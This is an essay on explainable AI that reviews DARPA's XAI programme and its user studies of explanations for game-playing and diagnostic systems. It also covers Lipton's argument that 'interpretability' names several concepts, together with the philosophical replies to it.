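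Prediction is the most common test, but the results are easy to misread. If a system is right 90% of the time, a person who knows the right answers and nothing about the system can predict 90% of its outputs. The test therefore needs cases where the system makes mistakes. Matt Turek of DARPA describes one study in his 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare worked on a system that looks for collapsed lungs in medical images and explains each decision by showing the radiologist well-chosen examples. In the study, radiologists predicted the algorithm's answer better than they predicted the condition itself. This suggests they had learned something about the algorithm and weren't relying only on their medical knowledge. Turek gives no figures and no comparison with radiologists who saw no examples, so it is unclear how much the examples contributed.

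Scoring each prediction as right or wrong also loses information. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in *Loss in Value*, a 2025 study of a program that plays an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe, used a finer score that Koujalgi and colleagues had proposed:

loss = |program's value for the move it made − program's value for the move the person predicted|

Suppose the program assigns a value of 60 to its chosen move, 58 to another and 5 to a third. A person who predicts the second move has a loss of 2, and one who predicts the third has a loss of 55. If predictions were scored only as right or wrong, both people would get the same score for understanding how the program plays.

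### The psychology behind the programme

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo has argued that explaining something helps people fit it into what they already believe and generalise from it to new cases. DARPA's tests depend on this ability to generalise, since someone who has understood a few explained decisions should then be better at predicting others. Gunning and Aha cite Tim Miller's 2017 review of social science research, which found that people usually want a contrastive explanation, about why one thing happened rather than another, and that they select one or two causes from the many that contributed.

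An old puzzle about causation shows why this selection matters. Some flowers died because nobody watered them. The gardener could have saved them, and so could the Queen of England, but people accept only the gardener's neglect as the explanation. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, use the puzzle to describe a difficulty they met at Charles River Analytics, which led one of DARPA's teams. They wanted to tell users which change in circumstances would have changed a program's decision. There were nearly always many such changes, some large and to one condition, others small and to several. The researchers could list them but had no general method for choosing which to give as the explanation.

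They also had to describe the changes in terms that a user would recognise. If a vision system misses a pedestrian, a useful explanation might be that it would have detected him in brighter clothes. But the system's inputs are pixels, and no single pixel represents clothing. So the team built a separate model of cause and effect, whose inputs were things a person would mention and whose outputs were the system's decisions. The quality of any explanation drawn from this second model is limited by how accurately it represents the system.

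Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and their colleagues on the psychology team described the steps by which an explanation might help. The user receives an output with an explanation, which they may or may not find satisfying. The explanation changes the user's mental model, which affects how well the user does the job. At first the user may trust or distrust the system outright. With a better mental model and more experience, the user develops appropriate trust, relying on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Any of these steps can fail. For example, a satisfying explanation may teach the user nothing, or a user with a sound mental model may lack the time to use it.

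In *Explainable AI* (2023), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues later reported interviews with 18 professionals who had built or used AI systems. The interviewees needed to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. Some wanted to be able to explain the system to others. They also wanted access to engineers and vendors they trusted, which no explanation interface provides. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they were getting. All 18 were well into their careers and had postgraduate degrees, so other users might want something different. Still, the answers cast doubt on the idea that every output should come with an explanation.

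### Five measures and four conditions

DARPA planned to measure the steps in this chain separately. Gunning and Aha list five kinds of measure.

| Measure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Users' ratings of how clear and useful the explanation is |
| Mental model | Understanding of single decisions and of the whole system, its strengths and weaknesses, what it will do, and how to intervene |
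| Task performance | Whether users decide better or do the job better, with some artificial tasks added to diagnose their understanding |
| Trust | Whether users know when to rely on the system and when not to |
| Correctability | Whether users can find errors and correct them |

The plan also had four experimental conditions. In one, people used the new system without explanations. In another, the system explained every decision or action. In the third, it gave partial explanations, so that researchers could see which parts mattered. In the fourth, people used the best available system that had not been designed to explain itself. Without this last condition, researchers could find that explanations help but not notice that the team had made the underlying model worse to produce them.

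Researchers should measure users' satisfaction and understanding separately. Suppose that 20 analysts see a video classifier's alerts, and 20 others see the same alerts with the important part of each frame highlighted. The second group rates the system's clarity at 4.4 out of 5, and the first group rates it at 3.1. But when both groups predict which of 20 new clips the classifier will flag, each gets 12 right on average. The highlighting shows the second group where to look, but they supply the reason for each alert themselves, so they are more satisfied without understanding the classifier any better.

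Hamid and colleagues observed something similar in their experiment with 69 people. One version of their game program explained each move it made by displaying the five moves it had rated highest. Over a third of the people who had this version singled the display out as useful. It helped them predict the next move as long as the game continued in the same direction. When the latest move had changed the situation, people kept choosing from the list, which was accurate for that move but out of date for the next, and they did worse than those who had never seen it. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a difference between the two versions on only one of 17 predictions, while the finer score showed visible differences on six.

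### What 12,700 participants found

Gunning and Aha report that five of the 11 development teams worked on data analysis, three on autonomous systems and three on both. The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the teams' work and, with the psychology team's help, gave them a common framework for their experiments. Each team chose its own test problem for the first round in autumn 2018. In their 2021 retrospective in *Applied AI Letters*, the programme's managers reported that they had later dropped the plan for shared problems, and concluded that there was no universal solution.

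Turek counts about 12,700 participants in the programme's user studies. About 10,800 of them worked through an experiment on their own, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call. The total covers many experiments with different systems, tasks and explanations, so it isn't the sample size for any one finding.

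According to Turek's summary, people preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only decisions, but explanations improved task performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need the help. Explanations were most useful when the system was wrong and in unusual cases, which makes sense, because someone who follows a correct recommendation will do well without knowing the reasons for it. The effort of interpreting explanations could also make people perform worse. Results could change over time, so a rating from a user's first hour may not hold a month later.

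Results like these can support a claim that a system is explainable in DARPA's sense, but only for users and tasks like those in the experiment. They can't show that DARPA chose the right definition, because its measures are based on the assumption that the purpose of an explanation is to help users. Someone who thinks an explanation must above all be true would instead need to compare it with the model's computation.

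The summary also reports a finding about advice from users to the system, the reverse of an explanation. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, let people give a self-driving system written rules, which it took as input and used to change its driving. Turek reports that this improved safety and users' trust, and that trust rose significantly more than with explanations alone. The rules can supply knowledge that the learning algorithm missed, much as Caruana's doctors could have supplied what they knew about asthma. People may also have good reason to trust a system more when they can change what it does. However, a rise in trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it, and the summary does not report trust separately for cases where the system was right and cases where it was wrong.

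### The Oregon State strategy game

Anderson and colleagues at Oregon State University ran one of the programme's most carefully controlled studies, to find out which explanations help people without AI training understand an agent (a program that chooses actions) trained by reinforcement learning. Commercial strategy games allow so many actions that participants would have paid attention to different things, so the researchers built a simple game. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants and must attack an object in one of them. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its friends are damaged. After each kill it moves to a new map with whatever health it has left.

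During training, the agent learned to estimate the future points that each attack would bring. The researchers divided the estimate into six types of reward, such as points for destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

Here s is the state of the game, a is a possible attack, and each term is the estimate for one type of reward. The agent picks the attack with the highest total. Suppose that attacking a fort has an estimate of 100 points from damage to enemies and −30 from damage to friends, while attacking a tank has 60 and −5. The totals are 70 and 55, so the agent attacks the fort. A user can see from the totals that the agent prefers the fort, but needs to see the parts, shown as a row of bars, to learn that it does so despite expecting more damage to friends.

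The other kind of explanation was a saliency map, a picture of the game with brighter colours on the objects that most affected an estimate. To make one, the computer changes one property of an object, for instance turning a friend into an enemy or altering its health by 30%, and measures how much the network's output changes. The researchers told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". This is easier to grasp than an accurate description, but it suggests that the network looks at particular objects, when the maps show only how sensitive its output is to changes in the input.

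The 124 participants came from the university, and none was a computer science major or had taken an AI course. Ninety-seven had played strategy games for at least ten hours. The researchers randomly assigned each session to one of four conditions: saliency maps, reward bars, both, or neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target and gave a reason before seeing its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions using a rubric based on four basic concepts, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score, with small bonuses for finer points and small deductions for errors.

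People who saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect). Neither kind alone significantly improved the descriptions compared with no explanation. When the researchers pooled the conditions, people with reward bars did better than people without them (p = 0.012). The evidence for saliency maps was weaker and not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.086).

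People also learned different things from the two kinds of explanation. Of the 46 participants who mentioned that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen reward bars. This is weaker evidence of understanding than it could be, because the tutorial had introduced the bars as the agent's prediction of its future score. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, gave better evidence by discovering a flaw that nobody could have found just by watching the agent play. Even for many attacks on enemies, the agent predicted large penalties for harming friends, although it never seemed to attack a friend when it had an alternative. The penalties were left over from training, when the agent sometimes attacked at random and so hit friends.

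Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death. Ten of the 15 participants who mentioned this had seen the maps, but about half of all participants had seen them too, so this is weak evidence.

The predictions were far less encouraging. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions, no condition was best throughout, and nobody seemed to improve with practice. On four of the 14 decisions, at least three quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations could add little. On some others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing among the four quadrants. On one of these, everyone who had only the reward bars predicted incorrectly. Unlike the saliency maps, the bars did not show how much the agent's own health affected its choice.

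At three decisions, participants with both explanations were the least accurate and those with none were the most accurate. One participant without explanations correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Participants with both tried to account for everything they had seen, and some complained that it was confusing. On every decision, having both explanations added more time than the sum of what each added alone. Participants with both also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

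So the group that described the agent best could not reliably predict it. This is awkward for DARPA's definition, which requires both understanding and prediction. The study may have been too short for understanding to lead to prediction, since participants had only 14 decisions to learn from and usually eight minutes for each. The right-or-wrong scoring may also have hidden some progress. But it is equally possible that knowing an agent's general aims does not help people much in predicting its choice between two targets of nearly the same value.

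### Explanation as a lesson

*From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes what the Oregon State team did next. The team suspected that people struggle to form a coherent picture of an agent that has no coherent model of its own world. They therefore built an agent that plays a game based on StarCraft II by predicting what will happen after each possible move and searching a tree of these futures. Eleven people saw the tree, and 11 saw an agent that did not look ahead. The first group made 48 remarks about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, and the second made 20. However, a tree gives people more to remark on, and the count does not show that the remarks were correct.

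The researchers then noticed that participants had to work out how to use the explanations while also making sense of the agent. They borrowed a method from the US Army, the after-action review, in which soldiers discuss what was supposed to happen, what did happen and why. Participants predicted the agent's moves, watched them, described what had happened, studied the explanation, and wrote down what they would change. In another experiment, two groups used the same explanations to look for ten flaws in an agent's reasoning, but only one group followed this procedure. That group reported an average of 13.2 problems per person, compared with 6.3 in the other group. It also found more of the ten flaws, and a larger share of the problems it reported were real.

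Dodge and colleagues conclude that learning from an explanation is much like learning in a classroom, where exercises matter as well as the textbook. They did not test which step made the difference, but they suspect that having to predict the agent's moves kept people from passively accepting them. An explanation that fails when people merely read it may therefore succeed when they have to work with it, which complicates any claim that a system is explainable.

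### When the agent has nothing to explain

The Charles River team began with an agent that had learned to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent seemed clever because it would approach an enemy and turn into a side street at the last moment. Druce and colleagues wanted to explain such moves by showing what the agent would have done if, for example, the enemy had not been there, but their method gave no sensible answers. After a long search for errors in the method, they began to suspect that the problem was in the agent.

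They removed enemies, moved the player, and marked parts of the board as already visited. Each change made the agent's score fall sharply, even though the game was no harder. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar positions but had learned no general rule for choosing moves. The researchers compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and can't say what he would have done in a different scene. They call its actions "fundamentally unexplainable". That seems too strong under DARPA's definition, since a user who learns that the agent fails in unfamiliar positions has learned about its weaknesses and future behaviour. The team discovered this failure, which their explanation method had not revealed, by changing the game and watching the results.

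For their final study, the researchers paired people with an AI helper in a small StarCraft II battle. An earlier version had been too complicated for anyone to learn in the hour or so available for explanations. In the new one, they built simple faults into the helper. One rule made it stop attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. The helper performed badly in about a third of the rounds, so players had a strong reason to learn when to use it. They played alone, then with the helper, and then with the helper again after studying explanations of its actions.

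After the explanations, players understood the helper better and scored higher. They got better at choosing when to use it, and many learned to work around its faults, for instance by luring enemies out of the bottom left corner. Practice might account for part of the improvement, but Druce and colleagues found no evidence that players improved significantly without explanations.

The players' first ideas about the helper were often badly wrong and hard to change. The players had 50 to 100 hours of experience with the game and knew its commercial AI opponents, which rarely do anything stupid. After a few failures, some decided the helper was terrible and hardly wanted to use it. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. Many described the helper as overwhelmed or scared, and one credited it with elaborate tactics when it may only have been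 attacking the nearest enemy. The researchers made progress by showing sharply contrasting examples of good and bad play, and by having players read explanations aloud and then say what each one meant.

This is good evidence that people can replace a wrong mental model with a right one if someone teaches them. But the lesson was unusually easy to teach, because the researchers had designed the helper's faults themselves, as rules short enough to state in a sentence. The Amidar agent's failures came from its training, and the team found no short rule that explained them.

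## Lipton's argument that interpretability is not one concept

DARPA's teams tested whether users understood a system because the call for proposals had set that goal. Most researchers who called a model interpretable in 2016 had no such goal, and Lipton concluded that they meant several different things by the word. He had questioned the term a year earlier in *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), a post on the data-science website KDnuggets, where he doubted that a large logistic regression is any less of a black box than a neural network. He developed the idea in the 2016 workshop paper, expanded it in 2017, and published it as a magazine article in 2018.

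The main argument is the same in all three versions. Lipton never sets it out in numbered steps, but it amounts to this:

1. To call a model interpretable is to say something definite only if the word has a fixed sense.
2. The papers that make such claims do not fix one.
3. The purposes for which people want interpretability differ, and sometimes conflict.
4. The properties that supposedly make a model interpretable also differ, and a thing can have one of them without another.

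He concludes that the word names several concepts, and that anyone who calls a model interpretable has to say which of them they mean.

Lipton's argument involves two separate claims. The first is that interpretability is underspecified, meaning that researchers use the word without defining it. The second is that it is heterogeneous, meaning that the word does not name a single thing. The first claim does not entail the second, because people may be unable to define a word whether it names one thing or several. People recognised gold for thousands of years before chemists could define it, and all that time they were talking about one substance. Jade, however, turned out in the nineteenth century to be two different minerals.

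The two claims also have different remedies. If interpretability is a single concept, like gold, researchers need one good definition. If it is several concepts under one name, like jade, any single definition will leave out part of what people have been calling interpretable, and researchers have to choose which meaning to use in each paper.

Lipton does not clearly separate the claim that "interpretability" is underspecified from the claim that it covers several concepts. In the 2018 article, he writes that either everyone agrees on a definition and nobody has bothered to write it down, or the term is ill-defined. This leaves out the possibility that researchers were all pursuing one thing that nobody had yet managed to define. Premises 1 and 2 support only the first claim, so the evidence for the second has to come from premises 3 and 4.

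### Papers that fix no meaning

Premise 1 would be too strong if it demanded a formal definition, since people say sensible things with words they cannot define. Doshi-Velez and Kim make a milder version of the point in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They found that researchers largely relied on a sense of "you'll know it when you see it". They consider this reasonable as a first test, because people are the right judges of what people can understand. But it can't settle comparisons. Some researchers call a model interpretable because it uses only a few features, and others because it compares each new case with a few typical ones, or prototypes. The test can't show whether a model that uses five features is more interpretable than one that uses five prototypes. Lipton needs premise 1 to mean only that, until somebody fixes a sense of the word, nobody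 can say what evidence would decide the matter.

Lipton bases premise 2 on his own reading of the literature and gives no count. A recent count is consistent with it. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from the three main machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. Based on its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% contained a formal definition of what the explanations were supposed to achieve.

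The second figure is less reliable because the researchers checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand, across all the questions, and agreed with 88% of them. The 12% error rate is as large as the share they were trying to measure. Even a generous correction for such errors would leave most of the papers without a formal definition, though some of those may have said in ordinary words what they meant, which would satisfy Lipton.

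A definition doesn't always help either. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human", but concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, the philosophers Beisbart and Räz (2022) say that a similar definition is of little use unless we already know what explanation and understanding are.

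### Causes, changing conditions and useful information

Lipton's third premise rests on a list of what he calls desiderata, the things people hope to get from an interpretable model. In the 2016 version he called them "motives" and listed four: trust, causality, transferability and informativeness. He added fair and ethical decision-making in 2017. Trust and fairness raise problems of their own, but the other three are enough to show how much the purposes differ.

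Scientists may hope to find hypotheses about causes in a model and then test them. In Lipton's example, a simple regression shows a strong association between birth defects and thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took around 1960, or between smoking and lung cancer. But such a model is trained only to predict well, and an unmeasured factor could cause both variables. Other statistical methods are designed to infer causes from records, but according to Lipton they tend to need strong assumptions, and practitioners seldom use them on large, complex datasets.

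A model can be easy to read and still be a poor guide to causes. In his 2015 post, Lipton discusses a logistic regression that diagnoses diabetes. If the features include both sugar intake and blood glucose, training shifts the weight towards blood glucose because it predicts diabetes much better. Sugar intake might then have a weight near zero, or even a negative one, instead of the positive weight one would expect. A reader who took the weights for causes would conclude that sugar is harmless.

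Transferability means that a model keeps working when conditions change. The pneumonia project showed that testing a model on cases from the same source as its training data cannot show whether it will. Sometimes people change the conditions on purpose. Lipton mentions image classifiers that fail on pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice. His longer example is credit scoring. FICO trains its models by logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. The features include the average age of a person's accounts, the number of late payments and the debt ratio.

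Borrowers can manipulate several of these. Suppose a woman owes $3,000 on credit cards with a combined limit of $6,000, or half of her available credit. If she asks for a higher limit and gets $10,000, she is using only 30%, and her score may go up although she owes the same amount. FICO and the credit bureau Experian even offer guides to improving one's rating. Lipton warns that the score may lose its predictive power if people game it in this way. In 2017 he wrote that such strategies do not fundamentally change a person's ability to pay a debt, but in the 2018 article they "may". This could be an editing slip, because the warning makes more sense with the earlier wording.

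Informativeness is the hope that a model will give a human decision-maker useful information beyond its output. The 2017 version illustrates this with a doctoral student who asks her advisor where to submit a paper. If the advisor only names a conference, the advice may be good, but the student cannot combine it with what she already knows because she does not know what it is based on. A doctor is in the same position when a diagnostic model gives her only a probability of cancer. The model would be more informative if it also showed her similar past cases, and she would not need to know how it works internally.

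Credit scoring also shows how two purposes can conflict. At the start of the 2018 article, Lipton describes someone who has been refused a loan and wants to know why, so that the next application will be stronger. The lender wants a score that keeps predicting who will repay. The more exactly the lender explains the score, the easier it becomes for applicants to raise it without becoming safer borrowers. Lipton doesn't draw this conclusion himself, though it follows from his examples. The conflict depends on which feature the lender explains, since an applicant who learns that late payments count against her and starts paying on time has probably become a safer borrower.

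Differences of purpose do not show that interpretability is several concepts. The same map can serve a hiker and an invading army, even though their purposes conflict. In the credit example, too, a single property (weights that people can read) helps the applicant and harms the lender. Premise 3 does establish that researchers ought to say what a model's interpretability is for, which is still good advice. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners why they had wanted explanations in a recent project (they could choose more than one answer), 20 said to understand patterns in data, 20 to increase trust, 18 to debug a model and three to comply with regulations. Lipton needs premise 4 to get from many purposes to many concepts.

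### The human decision-maker

Lipton sorts the properties that supposedly make a model interpretable into two broad groups, transparency and post-hoc explanations. A model is transparent if people understand how it works. Post-hoc explanations give information about a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. Lipton also applies the distinction to human beings.

A loan officer who turns down an application can say that the applicant missed four payments last year, and the applicant can check this and reply. But nobody, including the loan officer, can follow what went on in her brain, so she gives reasons without being transparent. A linear model with five features is transparent, because anyone can work through its sum with a pencil, but it gives no reasons in words unless somebody adds a program to produce them. Transparency and the ability to give reasons are therefore distinct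 properties. The word "interpretable" excludes the loan officer if it means transparent, and the linear model without such a program if it means able to give reasons.

Lipton returned to this comparison in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), a short paper for a symposium on interpretable machine learning. He asks whether a linear model is interpretable, gives a different answer for each of three senses of the word, and says that the answers for a human decision-maker are nearly opposite.

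| Sense of "interpretable" | Linear model | Human decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Yes | No |
| Explains its actions in words | Maybe, with a post-hoc method | Yes |
| Explains what its decisions depend on in the world | No | Yes, to some extent |

Some people in the debate argued that human decision-makers are interpretable because they can explain what they do, and that machines should be too. Others argued that we trust people with important decisions even though they are not interpretable, so it is unfair to demand more of machines. Lipton thinks both sides went wrong by not defining interpretability. The first group meant the ability to give reasons, which a machine could have without anyone understanding how it works. The second was right that brains are opaque, but this does not show that people's explanations are worthless. Lipton points out that every speaker at the symposium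 could explain why they had submitted a paper, and he doubts that anyone who says people can't explain their actions has stopped asking for explanations.

If an explanation has to be true, it is less clear that people explain their own decisions. Lipton suggests that people may make decisions by one process and explain them by another. He cites reports that when colleges attribute admissions decisions to virtues such as leadership, this often disguises racial or gender discrimination. The loan officer might likewise have been put off by the applicant's accent and found the missed payments afterwards. Someone who counts only true accounts as explanations could then deny that she had explained her decision. Interpretability would still not be a single concept, because truth is another property that an explanation can have or lack while people go on calling its source interpretable.

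### The gap between the score and the real cost

The desiderata are so varied that one may wonder why people ever used one word for them. Lipton has an answer, which is probably the most original part of the paper. He confines himself to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples whose correct outputs are known. (This excludes reinforcement learning, and with it DARPA's autonomous vehicles.) Researchers typically judge such a model by a score of the following form:

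error = average of L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the test cases

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for case i, yᵢ is the correct output, and L is the penalty for a discrepancy between the two. Two models that make the same predictions on the test cases get the same score, however much they differ in other ways. So when people who have seen the score still ask for an interpretation, Lipton infers that they care about something that predictions and correct outputs cannot capture. The demand arises from a mismatch between the objective that researchers train and test for and the real consequences of using the model.

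Lipton describes two ways in which a model's score can fail to reflect what people want from the model. Some goals are hard to write as a mathematical function. A hiring algorithm should account for ethics as well as productivity and legality, but it is hard to write a function that measures ethics. In other cases the function is adequate, but the training data don't match the conditions in which the model is used. This happens when an online shop's customers change their tastes, or when a model's own decisions alter the population it was trained on. The desiderata fit this pattern. A scientist wants to know about causes, but a model can score well by finding associations alone. Similarly, the score of a diagnostic model measures only how well it does without the doctor, who wants to make better diagnoses herself.

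This inference is plausible but not strictly valid. People may ask for an interpretation out of habit, or because they feel more at ease with a model they understand, and Lipton allows that such comfort may serve no obvious purpose. One could count comfort as another objective that the score leaves out, but then the diagnosis would apply to every request.

If the trouble lies in the objective or the data, replacing a neural network with a simpler model may not help. Lipton complains that people blame the opacity of neural networks for problems that all supervised learning shares. A linear model can't distinguish essential correlations from spurious ones either. In the 2018 article, he imagines a dataset in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier trained on it might label every orange object a basketball, and it would still score well on test images from the same source.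 Inspecting the model could reveal the mistake, but it would not make the model understand what a basketball is. Lipton writes that if people required whatever decides on loans to understand what a loan is, no conceivable interpretation technique could make a supervised model acceptable.

### Incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim reached a similar conclusion a few months after Lipton's workshop paper. They argue that the need for interpretability comes from an incomplete formalisation of the problem, and they distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's location may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate by how much and reason with the result. A formulation is incomplete if it omits something whose effect nobody can quantify.

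They give five kinds of example. Scientists want knowledge, but nobody can completely state what knowledge is. Engineers cannot list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail. A bank may want its loan decisions to be fair in a sense too abstract to program, or it may not have anticipated a bias. A clinical system might be designed to control cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. Two goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may compete. In each case, they suggest that explanations are one way to make the effects of the gap visible.

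They see no need for explanations where there is no such gap, or where it does not matter. Nobody needs an explanation of why a program picked an advertisement, since little depends on any one choice. Systems that prevent aircraft collisions do not need explanations either, although a great deal depends on them, because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the systems in practice.

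Only the cholesterol example is a mismatch in the narrow sense of training for the wrong objective. Incompleteness also covers the car, whose designers may know exactly what they want but be unable to test for it. It covers competing goals too, since designers may specify each goal fully without knowing how the goals trade off. Incompleteness is therefore the wider notion, although Lipton's second kind of mismatch, between the training data and the conditions of use, overlaps with the car example. Lipton asks researchers to choose a definition, while Doshi-Velez and Kim keep one short definition and suggest that the kind of explanation people need will depend on where the gap is and how serious it is.

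### Would a complete objective make interpretability idle?

If people want interpretability only because the objective leaves something out, they should lose interest in it once the objective is complete. Lipton comes close to saying this in the 2018 article, where he writes that if real-world goals were easy to express mathematically, researchers could put them into the objective and "the problem would be considered solved". He suggests richer objectives for future work, and one method he names is cost-sensitive learning, which the Pittsburgh rule-learners used to give missed deaths more weight. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention that fairness and privacy researchers have formalised some of their criteria and made progress on them without needing interpretability.

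Yet somebody has to decide that the objective is complete. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) similarly argues that, for explanations, nobody can formally validate whether a formalisation matches what people wanted. The Pittsburgh project's corrected objective still missed the danger of asthma, which only a rule revealed. Interpretability may therefore be most needed when people believe a complete objective has made it unnecessary.

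A thought experiment helps separate the purposes that a complete objective would serve from those it would not. Suppose two models give the same output for every possible input, but people can follow only one of them. A hospital that cares only about which patients it admits would prefer that model only because it is easier to check, and would have no preference if a perfect test had already done the checking. This hospital uses interpretability to find errors, and would not need it if it had a complete objective and the right data.

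A scientist who wants to know why some patients die would still prefer a model she can follow, because she wants knowledge as well as predictions. So would people who care about the reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself. Lipton's example is the law, which treats intentional killing as murder and unintentional killing as manslaughter, although the victim dies in both cases. If designers also wrote these wishes into the objective, for instance by rewarding a system when its users come to understand something, explanation would be part of what the system has to produce and so would still have a purpose.

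### One concept with many measures

A defender of interpretability could accept all of Lipton's examples and still hold that it is one concept. Health is one concept, and doctors measure it by blood pressure, lung capacity, mood and much else. People don't conclude that "health" is a confused word when someone does well on some of these measures and badly on others, like a marathon runner with severe depression.

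The comparison is fair, since premise 4 does not by itself prove that there is no common core. Beisbart and Räz propose one. They treat interpretability and explainability as the same thing and explain both in terms of understanding. They suggest that this is objectual understanding, the philosophical term for grasping a whole subject, which includes answers to several types of question. On this view, a loan officer's reasons and a readable formula each contribute to understanding a decision.

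Interpretability differs from health, though, because the properties on Lipton's list often work as alternatives. Any measure of health counts against a person's health if it is bad enough, and good lungs do not cancel severe depression. But when a loan officer has given satisfactory reasons for a decision, hardly anyone objects that they don't know how her neurons work. Even if the properties share a common core, Lipton's practical conclusion still holds. A company that advertised a pill as "improving health" would have to say whether it lowers blood pressure or lifts depression, and researchers who say that a method improves interpretability should likewise say which property it improves. Beisbart and Räz do not claim that a unified picture will emerge, and they say that the words themselves are not what matters in the end.

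Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a research project that could shed some light on the question, though they had a different purpose in mind. They imagine a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and in each cell a measure of how well people did the task with that method's help. Statistical techniques could then look for a few hidden factors that account for the pattern. Suppose a single factor were enough:

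benefit of method j for task i ≈ uᵢ × vⱼ

Here vⱼ would be a method's general quality and uᵢ how much a task benefits from it. As long as the u's were positive, the methods would rank in the same order on every task, and we could call one method more interpretable than another without specifying the task. But if rule lists helped auditors more than similar cases did, and the reverse was true for doctors, one factor could not describe the table. That result would support Lipton, at least on usefulness. Doshi-Velez and Kim warn that filling in the table would be expensive, because every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

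Many later writers have in effect accepted that the word covers several things. *Explainable AI needs formalization* treats "explanation" as an umbrella term for giving people information, and expects that spelling out what different people need will produce distinct problems. One example it cites, which Karimi and colleagues have stated precisely, is finding the smallest intervention on a model's inputs that would change its output in the desired way. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, distinguishes kinds of interpretability by which part of machine learning people want to explain and which part they use to explain it. The search for a single account continues, however. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) calls it an open question what formal conditions make a model interpretable, and offers a general theory meant to answer it. Even in this theory, a model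 is interpretable only *for* a particular person or other "target entity".

### An answer from the philosophy of science

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, think much of the confusion is unnecessary, because philosophers have been working out what an explanation is since the 1940s. They apply four established accounts of explanation to neural networks. The oldest is Hempel and Oppenheim's deductive-nomological account, in which one explains an event by deducing it from particular facts and at least one law. For example, a magnet beside a steel ball explains why the ball moved, given the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals. An explanation in the second account derives the event's probability from statistical laws, in the third it traces the causal processes that led to the event, and in the fourth it describes a mechanism made up of parts and their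 activities.

The main example Erasmus and colleagues use is a network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. To explain one of its classifications by the first account, one lists the numbers that represent the image, all the network's connections and weights, and the rule that the network assigns an image to the most probable class. The classification follows from these by deduction. The list is enormous, but Erasmus and colleagues argue that a valid deduction remains valid when it has more premises, so greater complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but never makes anything less explainable. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

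Their account separates questions that researchers often treat as one, and it would replace the supposed conflict between accuracy and explainability with one between accuracy and understanding. Unlike DARPA, they would count a printed trace of the pneumonia network as an explanation even if a doctor could not understand it. Beisbart and Räz find the distinction between explaining and interpreting rather stipulative. They object that computer scientists would not struggle to achieve explainability if it were so easy. They also object that these scientists want to understand a model and do not usually start with an explanation of it that needs improving.

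The definition is also a doubtful answer to Lipton. He made a claim about how machine-learning researchers were using a word, and a definition from 2020 can't show that they had all meant the same thing by it. It might show that they should mean one thing from now on. But the definition fits the loan officer badly, since her reasons aren't a simpler version of any explanation of her brain that anyone has. And "easier to understand" still leaves open who has to understand the explanation and for what purpose.

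### Doing without the notion

The philosopher Maya Krishnan drew a more radical conclusion in 2020. As Beisbart and Räz report her argument, the goals that interpretability serves can be described without mentioning interpretability, so people should pursue those goals directly. The goals she lists include justifying a model and dealing with discrimination. To find out whether a model discriminates, for example, one might compare its error rates for different groups, which requires no knowledge of how it works. According to Erasmus and colleagues, she also worries that the search for a definition leads people to focus too narrowly on making networks more transparent when other solutions are available.

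Erasmus and colleagues are persuaded that there are other solutions, but deny that this is a reason to give up on defining the word. Beisbart and Räz reply that understanding may have value in itself. They add that interpretability may be like money, which is useful because it serves almost any purpose, including ones we haven't thought of yet. The comparison assumes much of what Lipton disputes. A person can spend the same banknote anywhere, but similar past cases may help a doctor make a diagnosis and be of little use to an auditor.

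The part about unforeseen purposes is more persuasive. To pursue a goal directly, people have to know what to test for, and the asthma pattern, for example, came as a surprise. Krishnan's advice works well for known problems but helps less with the incompleteness that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe, where people do not know what they have left out.

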